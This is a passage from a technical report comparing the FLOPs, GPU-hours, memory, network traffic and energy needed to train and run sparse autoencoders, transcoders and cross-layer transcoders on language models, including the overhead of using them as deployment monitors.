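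GPU-hours don't show how much memory training needs. One H100 could complete 210 GPU-hours of work in about nine days, but holding the smaller CLT's training state in FP32 takes at least 14 H100s. The larger CLT needs at least 81 (both counts are calculated here). A team with eight GPUs can't train the larger CLT just by running them longer, unless it keeps most of the training state outside GPU memory and accepts much slower transfers.

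CLT-Forge's Llama run can be used to check the assumed utilisation. The same method gives an estimate of about 21 GPU-hours for that run, but it took 141. At that speed, the smaller Gemma CLT would take about 1,400 GPU-hours (all calculated here). Anthropic's own code is probably faster than an academic library, but Ameisen and colleagues don't report the utilisation of any real run.

Anthropic's 30-million-latent CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published the model's depth or width. If they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 123,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, and the FP32 training state would have filled at least 484 H100s (calculated here). These figures only illustrate the scale, since a different depth or width could change both severalfold.

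### Network traffic per GPU

With hundreds of GPUs, communication between servers becomes the main concern. In Anthropic's set-up, for a model with L layers, a CLT uses the same FLOPs per GPU as a set of per-layer transcoders but L times as much network bandwidth. Each GPU devotes the same share of its memory to parameters, and every parameter takes part in the same number of operations per token, so the FLOPs are equal. The CLT needs more bandwidth because any GPU that holds part of it may contribute to all L layers and so has to exchange all L reconstructions, whereas the GPUs that hold one layer's transcoder only have to combine that layer's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone training CLTs to spend more time profiling and optimising network operations.

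Sparse kernels would make the network more likely to be the bottleneck, because they reduce the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent exchanging data between GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented them. They note that JumpReLU passes some gradient to inactive latents and that a sparse kernel would skip this gradient, but they think it plausible that skipping it doesn't matter.

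They suggest dividing the decoder differently, which they hadn't implemented either. Each GPU would hold the decoder weights of all latents, but only for a slice of the output entries, so it could compute the error on its slice without adding up partial reconstructions. To know which latents are active, the GPUs would exchange short lists of indices and values, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. For the Llama CLT, the reconstructions take 66 KB per token in 16-bit numbers, while the lists take about 2 KB at 6 bytes per entry if each layer has about 22.5 active latents (both sizes calculated here). Lindsey and colleagues recommend the same approach when a CLT outgrows one eight-GPU server, and say TopK makes it especially simple because the lists always have the same length.

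### Sharing decoder weights

Another option is to use fewer weights. *Cross-Layer Coding* can share one decoder among all the layers a latent writes to, which cuts the number of decoders for GPT-2 small from 78 to 12 and reduces the parameter count to that of per-layer transcoders.

Lindsey and colleagues tested two kinds of sharing. In the first, each latent reused one direction for every layer, which worked well only with added learned scales and offsets. This method saved memory but not FLOPs. In the second, which they call incremental CLTs, each latent has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activity at a layer is the running sum of its encoders' outputs up to that layer. Incremental CLTs take no more FLOPs than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. They did about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and with a linear skip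 path they matched ordinary CLTs. The researchers were still investigating that last result.

*fmxcoders* (2026) applies a related approach to crosscoders in which every latent has its own weights at every layer. Such crosscoders have as many parameters as L separate SAEs. The paper replaces these weights with a product of smaller arrays shared across layers, arguing that independent weights relearn the same cross-layer feature at each layer.

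### CLTs and per-layer transcoders at equal compute

Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model, giving both 10 million latents. They used each to build attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output on one prompt. Averaged over a set of prompts, the CLT's graphs had shorter paths from input to output and attributed less of the influence to unexplained error. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the transcoders. On another prompt, 61% of the influence ran from input to output entirely through latents with the CLT, compared with 37% with the transcoders.

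However, a comparison at equal numbers of latents favours the CLT. Only 17 of the model's layers have an MLP, so the CLT had about five times as many parameters and, with dense products, took about five times the FLOPs per token (calculated here). At a fixed training cost, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some metrics and comparable on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer latents in total to reach a given performance, which makes up for the extra compute per latent.

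Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents per layer in the CLTs and 131,072 in the per-layer transcoders so that the parameter counts were roughly equal. CLTs generally gave better graphs at the same sparsity, but the transcoders were not dramatically worse. Equal parameter counts mean about equal dense FLOPs and equal memory, but not equal time. The CLT exchanges more data between GPUs, and all its layers have to be trained together, whereas a team can train per-layer transcoders one at a time on a single GPU. Sparse kernels would help the CLT more, because it has a quarter as many encoder weights and the encoders would account for most of the remaining arithmetic.

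The shorter paths may also be partly an artefact. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post, reports a test on a toy model whose true computation was known. The CLT matched the model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, since one latent that writes to many layers adds less to the penalty than a chain of latents. The post's evidence from real language models is only preliminary. If the effect is common in those models, some of a CLT's extra memory and network traffic is used to produce graphs that are simpler than the computation they describe.

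## GPU-hours and energy

The comparisons so far cover a single step or training run. A research project trains many dictionaries to find good settings, repeats some of the runs, evaluates the results and labels the latents. FLOP comparisons between designs omit this work, which can take hundreds of times as many GPU-hours as one run.

### One project's thousand GPU-hours

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and itemised the compute they used. Training a transcoder on one layer took about 3 hours on one H200 in most configurations.

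| Item | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| TopK training and sweeps on one layer | about 300 |
| Five transcoders covering all 34 layers | about 140 |
| JumpReLU sweeps | 225 to 350 |
| Caching activations for sparse probing | about 75 |
| Attribution graphs | about 65 |
| Caching activations for an automated interpretability test | about 40 |
| Testing for latents that detect two-word phrases | about 30 |
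| Other evaluations and case studies | up to 21 |

The entries add up to between 900 and 1,020 GPU-hours, about a quarter of them for evaluation (calculated here). Shabalin and Piotrowski give a slightly higher total of 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, or 330 to 400 times the length of one 3-hour run. In *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a related sparse-coding project, a typical run took about 2 hours on an A100 and the whole project took about 350, or about 175 times as long.

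Even the higher total for the transcoder project is incomplete. It excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers, although the researchers say most of their entries are overestimates. It also excludes several thousand CPU-hours spent fitting the probes. The researchers made at least 73,000 calls to Claude models, which they used to judge whether latents and groups of activations had distinct meanings, but the GPU-hours omit these calls because they ran on someone else's hardware.

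The all-layer transcoders took about 0.8 GPU-hours per layer (calculated here), compared with 3 for a typical single-layer run. Sharing one pass of the base model among all layers could explain part of the difference, but the dictionaries may also have been narrower.

### When evaluation takes longer than training

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in about 84 H100-hours, then used 500 to 650 H100-hours to evaluate snapshots saved during training. The project studied the benchmarks themselves, so it evaluated unusually many snapshots. But each snapshot took 2.0 to 2.7 GPU-hours to evaluate (calculated here), nearly as long as the 3 hours needed to train one of the smaller SAEs. By contrast, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports 24 hours of training on an A100 and 10 minutes of evaluation.

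Chanin's results also suggest that researchers often need more than one run per design. Four variants of a Matryoshka SAE were each trained with three random seeds, and the differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only 7 of 34 scores. Repeating runs multiplies the compute for both training and evaluation, and Chanin trained the longer SAEs with only one seed because more would have been too expensive. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory work, used two to three times the reported compute. By this report's calculation, that is roughly 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours.

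Labelling can add API fees. A language model writes a description of each latent, and a second tests the description on new text. Chanin spent about $30 on OpenAI's API for at least 20 rounds of 1,000 latents, or at most $1.50 a round. At that price, labelling a dictionary with 262,144 latents would cost up to about $390, and one with 16 million up to $24,000 (all three figures calculated here). The time depended mostly on how fast the API responded, so a GPU reserved for the job could be idle for much of it.

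The largest total is about 330 GPU-days on H100s, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues at T-Tech (2025) report in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, the current version of the KronSAE paper. It covers all their experiments, including preliminary ones, and equals 7,920 GPU-hours, twice what Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a CLT on Gemma 2 9B. The main sweep varied four settings at three layers of two language models. If the researchers trained every valid combination, this sweep alone took 864 runs of 250 million tokens each (calculated here).

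Balagansky and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report using only about 20 H100-days for HierarchicalTopK, again including preliminary experiments. A project's total depends heavily on how many configurations the researchers try, so the gap is not evidence that KronSAE is slow to train.

### An H100-hour has no fixed exchange rate

Three projects report about 3 GPU-hours for one training run, but they processed very different amounts of data in that time. In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), a run on one H100 covered 123 million tokens, with the SAE in FP32. Chanin's shorter runs each covered 300 million tokens on the same type of GPU, mostly in BF16. The TopK transcoders for Gemma 3 4B were trained on about 490 million tokens (calculated here) on an H200. The base models and dictionaries also differed, so the GPU-hours alone don't show which code was fastest.

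GPU-hours can differ widely even when one team uses one type of GPU. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes two SAEs trained with the same corpus and the same ratio of latents to input entries. The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100-hours (four GPUs for 29 hours), and the one for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352 (eight GPUs for 44 hours). The second SAE took longer even though its dictionary has 44% fewer weights (calculated here), because its model has narrower activations. The paper doesn't explain the difference in GPU-hours.

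Sharing activations can make GPU-hours per dictionary look very low. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B took 60 hours on two A800s, a variant of the A100. If these are elapsed hours, each SAE took 4 GPU-hours (calculated here). Running the base model halfway separately for each SAE would have required the GPUs' full peak speed for that entire time (also calculated here), so the SAEs probably shared activations.

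GPU-hours are difficult to convert between types of GPU because newer chips improve compute speed and memory bandwidth by different amounts. An H100 has 3.2 times the BF16 speed of an A100 but only 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of the 80 GB version. In the example from earlier sections (an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 tokens per step), one H100-hour does the work of 2.6 A100-hours with dense products, but only 1.9 with sparse kernels. One H200-hour does the work of 1.1 H100-hours with dense products and 1.3 with sparse kernels. We calculated these rates by assuming that every operation runs at the hardware's limit. In real code, utilisation differs between chips, which changes the rates.

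### How to measure a GPU's energy use

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure energy on H100 and H200 GPUs through NVIDIA's management software. The first reads the average power over the last second, which must be added up over time to get energy. The second reads a counter of the total energy used so far, so the difference between two readings is the energy used between them.

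An SAE training step can take about 10 milliseconds, so a one-second power average can't separate the encoder from the Adam update. Vellaisamy and colleagues solve a similar problem for language models by running each kernel repeatedly on its own. They read the energy counter over three half-second windows and subtract the power the GPU draws when the model is loaded but no kernel is running. The same procedure could measure the energy used by each part of an SAE step.

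Power readings from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, can be misleading. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested the tool on more than 70 GPUs and found that its readings covered only 25% of the running time on A100s and H100s. The errors may largely average out over a training run of several hours, but the readings for a benchmark lasting a few seconds could be far off.

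A GPU also draws power while it waits for a disk, another GPU or an API, so slow data loading increases energy use without adding any FLOPs. Idle power depends on the chip. Cerebras's accelerator draws 80% of its rated power when idle, according to *The xPU-athalon* (2026). Accounting for the energy used by the rest of the server and the cooling requires a separate meter or an estimate for the data centre.

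### Energy falls between FLOPs and time

Memory-bound work often draws less than a GPU's rated power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H100 needs only about 350 W, half its rating, to reach full memory bandwidth in a standard test. In *RPU* (2026), an H100 running a language model drew 90% of its rated power during prompt processing, which is compute-bound, and 34% during text generation, when it used only 32% of its memory bandwidth.

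Moving data can take substantial energy even when the GPU draws less power. At 350 W and 3.35 TB/s, an H100 uses about 104 picojoules per byte moved (calculated here). *RPU* gives about 1 picojoule per FLOP for compute-bound work. Moving a byte therefore takes about as much energy as 100 FLOPs, but as much time as 295. Data movement thus matters more for energy than a FLOP count suggests, but less than it does for time.

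The table applies this to the example SAE on an H100. The energy figures assume 700 W for compute-bound parts and 350 W for the rest. All values are this report's own calculations.

| Per training step | Dense products | Sparse kernels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 7.4 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 6.0× |
| Shortest time | 11.7 ms | 6.6 ms | 1.8× |
| GPU energy | 6.7 J | 2.8 J | 2.4× |

Sparse kernels save more energy than time here because they mostly remove work that runs at full power. This result depends on the chip. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that the H200 draws at least 550 W in the same memory test, which means it uses about 10% more energy per byte than the H100 (calculated here). Moving memory-bound work to H200s would reduce GPU-hours but not energy. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) tested a laptop GPU and a small embedded GPU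 and found that average power was essentially the same for compute-bound and memory-bound work, so on such hardware energy would be nearly proportional to time.

Operators can also save power by lowering the GPU's clock speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains that on an H200, this slows compute-bound work, whereas text generation remains limited by memory at any clock speed. In the H100 example, lowering the clock speed by 20% would lengthen a dense step by 16% but a sparse step by only 5% (calculated here). This assumes that memory bandwidth stays constant, which is no longer true at very low clock speeds.

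### Converting GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours

When energy wasn't measured, researchers can estimate it by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power. For KronSAE, 7,920 GPU-hours at 700 W comes to about 5,500 kWh (calculated here). This is an upper estimate for the GPUs, which would have drawn less power when idle or memory-bound. Kurochkin and colleagues don't state which version of the H100 they used, and the PCIe version has half the rated power. The project's total electricity use could be higher than this estimate, which excludes the rest of the servers and the cooling. If those added 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 8,300 kWh. The same method gives 700 to 840 kWh for the GPUs in Shabalin and Piotrowski's project (also calculated here).

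*SCR* (2022), a computer-vision paper, applies this method to 5,865 hours on older V100 GPUs and estimates 1,759 kWh. Its listed exclusions include CPUs, cooling, storage and some hyperparameter searches. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) warns that such estimates are difficult to make afterwards and recommends that papers with large compute requirements report their energy use.

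A search of arXiv found no published measurement of the energy used to train an SAE or a transcoder. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) gives the closest interpretability figure the search found, 600 kWh of electricity for visualising units in seven vision models. That figure is also an estimate based on GPU time and rated power.

### Measured energy savings from sparse kernels in language models

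The nearest measured evidence comes from Sakana AI's work with NVIDIA on sparse kernels for language models. The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and added a penalty that left, on average, only 24 to 39 of the MLP's 5,632 hidden units nonzero per token. As in an SAE, only the matrix product that finds the active units has to stay dense.

Their format, TwELL (tile-wise ELLPACK), avoids the separate scan that made building the index slow in the JumpReLU benchmark. As the GPU finishes each tile of the dense product, the TwELL kernel packs the tile's non-zero values and their positions into a short list before writing them to memory. A second kernel reads these lists and computes the rest of the MLP in one pass.

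Sakana AI compared the sparse models with ordinary ones on H100 PCIe GPUs:

| Parameters | Forward-pass speed | Energy per token, ordinary | Energy per token, sparse | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | 1.63 mJ | 1.43 mJ | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | 3.71 mJ | 3.17 mJ | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | 5.73 mJ | 4.87 mJ | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | 7.85 mJ | 6.51 mJ | +21.9% |

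Average accuracy on seven language tasks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary models' average. In the largest model, the kernels skip about 40% of the forward pass's arithmetic by this report's calculation, but time and energy per token each fell by only 17%.

Multiplying energy per token by speed gives an average power of about 690 W for both versions of this model (calculated here), so the energy saving came from finishing sooner. That is almost twice the rated power of one H100 PCIe, which suggests that the energy figures cover more than one GPU. The relative saving is unaffected if energy was measured the same way for both versions. With stronger sparsity, the researchers measured a drop in power of less than 3%.

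An SAE could save more, since sparse kernels can remove five sixths of its training arithmetic. But the training results are harder to apply. The largest sparse model saved enough memory to use a larger micro-batch (the number of tokens processed at once) than the ordinary one, which probably contributed to its 21.9% gain. Sakana AI reports energy only for the forward pass, which has no Adam update. In the SAE example, Adam and the decoder rescaling account for more than 40% of the estimated energy of a sparse training step (calculated here).

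## How the choice of metric changes which methods look scalable

Most of the measurements so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To compare the methods at a larger scale, this section uses a hypothetical dense transformer with L = 64 layers, d = 8,192, and a dictionary of F = 1,048,576 latents for every layer. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, so this model has about 52 billion, excluding embeddings. All figures for it are this report's calculations for H100s and BF16 weights, and the times are lower bounds.

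### Running the dictionaries while the model serves users

A developer might run dictionaries during deployment to watch for particular concepts. This only needs the encoders:

```
encoder FLOPs / layer FLOPs  =  2dF / 24d²  =  F / 12d  ≈  10.7
```

Monitoring one layer therefore adds 17% to the model's total arithmetic, while monitoring all 64 layers adds 10.7 times the model's own arithmetic. Dictionaries at three sites in each layer, like those that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides for smaller Qwen3 models, would roughly triple both figures.

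These ratios apply when the model processes a prompt, because it handles many tokens at once and is compute-bound. When it generates a reply, it produces one token at a time, and with few simultaneous users the time needed to read the weights limits its speed. One encoder has 17 GB of weights, which take 5.1 ms to read, and the model has 103 GB, which take 31 ms of GPU time. The ratio of encoder time to model time for all layers is again 10.7, because the GPUs read each weight once per step in both cases.

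A monitor that only has to raise an alarm doesn't need to run at every token. It can save the activations and encode a thousand tokens together, which makes the encoder compute-bound even though generation is not.

| Situation | Extra GPU time, one layer | Extra GPU time, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 17% | 10.7× |
| Writing one reply, encoding every token at once | 17% | 10.7× |
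| Writing one reply, encoding 1,000 saved tokens together | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| Writing 64 replies together, encoding saved tokens | 3.6% | 2.3× |

The FLOPs per token are the same in every row. Delayed monitoring appears to add little overhead in the third row mostly because generating a single reply uses the GPU so inefficiently. Results on a busy server would be closer to the last row. Delayed monitoring also rules out steering, because the dictionary has to change the activations before the model continues. None of this reduces memory use. The 64 encoders take 1.1 TB, which requires at least 14 H100s, compared with two for the model.

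If the developer knows in advance which latents matter, most of the encoder is unnecessary. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built a monitor that labels the topic of each token as Gemma 3 writes it. They chose 150 latents in each of ten layers, so the monitor needs only the encoder rows for those latents. For the 1-billion-parameter model, these rows contain 1.73 million weights, compared with 378 million in the ten complete SAEs. Monitoring 150 latents in every layer of the hypothetical model would add about 0.15% to its arithmetic. This works with JumpReLU, but a TopK SAE would need all the other pre-activations to determine whether a chosen latent is active.

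Such a monitor may not need an SAE. Mallagundla and Patel found that classifiers trained on the raw activations were about as accurate, though larger. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the SAE versions were 1.3 to 3.5 times smaller, counting the encoder rows as part of the monitor (this report's calculation).

### Measured slowdowns

Few published measurements cover SAEs running inside a model. In *Dr. No* (2026), steering a vision-language model through an SAE raised the time for ten multiple-choice questions from 839 to 847 ms, which is within the noise (the standard deviation was 11 to 12 ms over five rounds). Memory rose by 0.5 GiB. At 84 ms per question, the model can't have generated much text, so this is mainly a test of processing prompts. The encoder and decoder for one layer of the hypothetical model would take 64 times as much memory as the weights added in *Dr. No* (calculated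 here).

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that steering through an SAE at one layer took 0.92 ms per token with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 ms with 131,000 on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's overhead figure of 13 to 29 times is relative to adding a single vector to the activations, not to running the model. Reading all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 4.8 ms on an H100 (calculated here), so 2.2 ms would be a substantial delay on a well-optimised server but might barely be noticeable in slower research code.

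The paper also shows how to avoid the delay. If steering always adds the same amounts to the same latents, the SAE's reconstruction cancels out of the equations, leaving one fixed vector to add. Adding this vector gave the same activations as running the SAE, to within rounding error, and took under 0.08 ms. The SAE is needed at run time only if the intervention depends on which latents are active.

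A dictionary can also be part of the model's computation. *Beyond Dense States* (2026) put a sparse transcoder inside a model that reasons in activations instead of words. This lengthened each step by 19% (calculated here), from 8.98 to 10.66 ms. These slowdowns all involve dictionaries far smaller than a million latents per layer.

### Training one million latents per layer

Comparing per-layer transcoders with a CLT shows how much the metrics can differ for training. The table covers both methods for the hypothetical model, with k = 64 active latents per layer and batches of 131,072 tokens.

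| Metric | Per-layer transcoders | CLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token, dense products | 6.6 trillion | 110 trillion | 17 |
| FLOPs per token, sparse kernels | 1.10 trillion | 1.11 trillion | 1.01 |
| GPU-hours per billion tokens, sparse kernels, no network | 365 | 1,240 | 3.4 |
| FP32 training state | 17.6 TB | 295 TB | 17 |
| GPUs of 80 GB needed to hold it | 220 | 3,700 | 17 |

With sparse kernels, the FLOP counts differ by less than 1%, because both designs have the same encoders. The cross-layer transcoder still takes 3.4 times as many GPU-hours, because it fetches far more decoder rows and Adam updates 17 times as many weights.

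Network communication widens the gap. The computation for each CLT step would take 0.16 s on 3,700 GPUs, but exchanging the partial reconstructions would take about 0.7 s, even if the eight GPUs in each server pool their links. If the exchange determines the step time, a billion tokens take roughly 1.5 hours with the CLT and 1.7 hours with the per-layer transcoders on their 220 GPUs. The elapsed times are about equal, but the CLT uses 15 times as many GPU-hours. Exchanging short lists of active latents, as Ameisen and colleagues suggested, would cut the traffic about 40-fold and remove most of the time added by the exchange.

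Lower precision would reduce these GPU counts, which assume 16 bytes per parameter. chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B using one H100. With BF16 weights and 8-bit optimiser averages, training used 45.5 GiB and took 0.8 seconds per step, while the full-precision version did not fit in the GPU's memory. The lower-precision run used about 10 bytes per parameter, including working memory, and at that rate the hypothetical model would need about 140 GPUs for per-layer transcoders and 2,300 for a CLT (calculated here).

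The smaller format can cause errors that standard tests miss. In a narrower SAE, 8-bit averages left probing scores unchanged but made the reconstruction of rare, very large activations 23 times worse. Using random instead of fixed rounding reduced the error to about twice that of full precision and added 1.6% to the step time. The million-latent run shows that training at that size is possible, but chanind-goodfire tested quality only up to 524,288 latents.

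### Mixture-of-experts base models

Many of the largest models are no longer dense. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (*LLMs4All*, 2025), and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of a trillion (AIwire, *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2*, 2025). An ordinary dictionary, however, passes every token through its whole encoder.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) allows a direct comparison between SAEs for a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. Its SAEs for the dense Qwen3-8B have 65,536 latents and d = 4,096. The wider SAEs for the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, have twice as many latents (131,072) and half the d (2,048), so the encoders are the same size.

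| Encoders on all layers, relative to the base model (calculated here) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token | 1.2× | 4.3× |
| Memory for weights | 1.2× | 0.43× |

Monitoring the mixture-of-experts model looks more than three times as demanding by FLOPs, but less than half as demanding by memory. Generation time can follow either row, depending on how many replies the GPU generates at once. For a single reply, the GPU reads only the experts that the current token uses, so the encoders take about 4.3 times as long as the model. When there are enough simultaneous replies to use nearly every expert, the GPU reads all 30 billion weights, and the ratio falls towards 0.43 as long as the work stays memory-bound. A Switch SAE would similarly use only part of the dictionary for each token, though nobody seems to have tried one on this kind of model.

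### Dictionaries on the largest models

Developers have trained dictionaries on models much larger than the hypothetical model, but have published little about the resources this required. Besides OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 and Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude models, the public examples come mainly from Goodfire. It released SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter dense model (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), then two for DeepSeek R1, each trained on different reasoning data. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the R1 SAEs as the first public dictionaries for any model of that size, but gives no training time or GPU-hours.

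For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire reported how long it took to collect activations, but not the SAE's training time or width. Running 3 billion tokens through the model's 32 billion active parameters takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 54 GPU-hours if the GPUs were H100s at full speed. Collection actually took about 476 GPU-hours (both GPU-hour figures are calculated from published numbers), so utilisation was around 11%, even though engineers had specifically optimised the system.

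*Qwen-Scope* is the broadest recent release for which the inputs to a FLOP estimate are public. It covers every layer of seven models, the largest of which are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion. Alibaba Cloud states that the SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens. If each of the 544 SAEs was trained on all of those tokens once, training took about 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with dense products. That would take about 900 H100-hours at the speed of chanind-goodfire's code for 524,288 latents, or about 8,100 GPU-hours at the speed Vafaii and colleagues measured on H200s for the same width (all three estimates calculated here). The actual GPU time depends on the code and hardware, which the FLOP count leaves out, and sparse kernels could make it lower than either estimate.

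### Eight methods under four metrics

The next table uses the same hypothetical model and batches as before, with a dictionary on all 64 layers. C marks a value calculated here, M a published measurement and U an unknown. FLOPs are relative to TopK with dense products, and the other rows assume sparse kernels. The GPU-hours exclude the network and optional decoder rescaling. The Switch SAE has 16 experts, KronSAE halves the encoder, and the iterative encoder is matching pursuit with 85 steps. The measured times come from much smaller dictionaries.

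| Method, fewest FLOPs first | FLOPs per token | Measured time | Training state | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | 0.01× (C) | about 11× faster than TopK in one informal replication (M) | 17.6 TB (C) | 65 (C) |
| KronSAE | 0.08× (C) | shorter than a standard SAE's, shown only as a plot (M) | 13.2 TB (C) | 220 (C) |
| TopK, sparse kernels | 0.17× (C) | forward pass 1.8× faster than dense (M), full step (U) | 17.6 TB (C) | 365 (C) |
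| Per-layer transcoders | 0.17× (C) | no comparison with SAEs (U) | 17.6 TB (C) | 365 (C) |
| CLT | 0.17× (C) | no comparison with per-layer transcoders (U) | 295 TB (C) | 1,240 (C) |
| JumpReLU | 0.17× to 1× (C) | no comparison with TopK (U) | 17.6 TB (C) | 365 to 1,930 (C) |
| TopK, dense products | 1× (C) | the usual baseline (M) | 17.6 TB (C) | 1,930 (C) |
| Iterative encoder | 14× (C) | up to 4× a conventional SAE's (M) | 8.8 TB (C) | 27,000 (C) |

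JumpReLU has a range because it's unclear whether training can skip the gradients of inactive latents. When the methods are ranked by training state, the iterative encoder moves from last place to first because it has no encoder weights to store, and the CLT drops to last. Ranking by GPU-hours gives nearly the same order as ranking by FLOPs, but the gaps are smaller. The Switch SAE takes 16 times fewer FLOPs than TopK with sparse kernels, but only 5.6 times fewer GPU-hours.

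The entries in the measured column can't be ranked because they have different baselines, widths and GPUs, and half of them lack the comparison that would matter most. Extrapolating from small tests is also risky. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) timed an iterative method with 200 steps against SAEs and found similar running times up to about 1,000 latents. Beyond 10,000 latents, the iterative method slowed sharply and took up to 6,000 seconds.

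Batch size matters nearly as much as the design. With 4,096 tokens per step instead of 131,072, the Adam optimizer takes most of the time, and KronSAE is as fast as the Switch SAE despite using eight times the FLOPs. The speedup from sparse kernels on TopK also falls from 5.3-fold to 2.4-fold (calculated here).

### The argument for FLOPs and the argument for time

The main argument for FLOPs is that they describe a method rather than its implementation. chanind-goodfire and Vafaii and colleagues timed almost the same training step, for a BatchTopK SAE with 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B. chanind-goodfire measured 0.255 seconds on one H100, and Vafaii and colleagues measured 0.287 seconds on eight H200s. The dense FLOP count is identical, but the total GPU time differs ninefold (calculated here). Number formats explain part of this difference, but with half as many latents, full precision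 slowed chanind-goodfire's step by a factor of only 1.4. If two research groups compared their methods using these two programs, a ninefold difference in GPU time could be unrelated to the methods.

Memory measurements also depend on implementation details. In chanind-goodfire's first attempt, all eleven number formats ran out of memory at the same width because a few small values kept in full precision forced the largest array into full precision too. Fixing this halved peak memory and doubled the width that fit on the GPU.

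FLOPs also suit scaling laws, which predict the result of a large run from smaller ones. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs to training compute C, measured as a fraction of the FLOPs used to pretrain GPT-4:

```
error  =  0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)
```

A curve in GPU-hours would need refitting for every new chip and every improvement to the code.

A FLOP count also assumes an implementation, sometimes one that nobody has written. The CLT's 17-fold disadvantage disappears if the count assumes sparse kernels, and Mudide and colleagues' count for the Switch SAE assumes routing that their released code lacked.

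The argument for measuring time is that researchers pay for GPUs by the hour, not by the FLOP. Under the scaling law, if sparse kernels gave six times as much training for the same budget, the part of the error that more compute can remove would fall by 14%. With the 2.4-fold gain calculated for small batches, it would fall by 7% (both percentages are calculated here). A team that chose its method by FLOPs would therefore expect twice the improvement it would get.

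However, ranking methods by time alone would favour those that already have good kernels, since a slow time may only mean that nobody has optimised the method yet. T-Tech's kernels cut the slowdown for HierarchicalTopK from 2.3 times to 1.3 times without changing the method, and new designs usually start with worse code than established ones.

The roofline model resolves some of this disagreement because its times include memory traffic but don't depend on code quality. For the hypothetical model with large batches, it predicts a 5.3-fold gain from sparse kernels for TopK. This is close to the sixfold saving in FLOPs, so a FLOP count is a reasonable guide there. For the CLT, a FLOP count is a poor guide at any batch size. But the roofline model can't predict how close real code will come to the limit, and the ninefold gap between two programs for the same SAE is larger than most of the differences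 between methods.

Comparisons by FLOPs and by hours both need a fair measure of quality, because a method that reaches a given explained variance faster is only better if explained variance reflects the quality of the reconstruction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in some models almost all the variance lies along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On such a model, two methods could have similar explained variance even if one reconstructs much less of what a researcher wants to study, and measuring FLOPs or hours would not reveal the difference.
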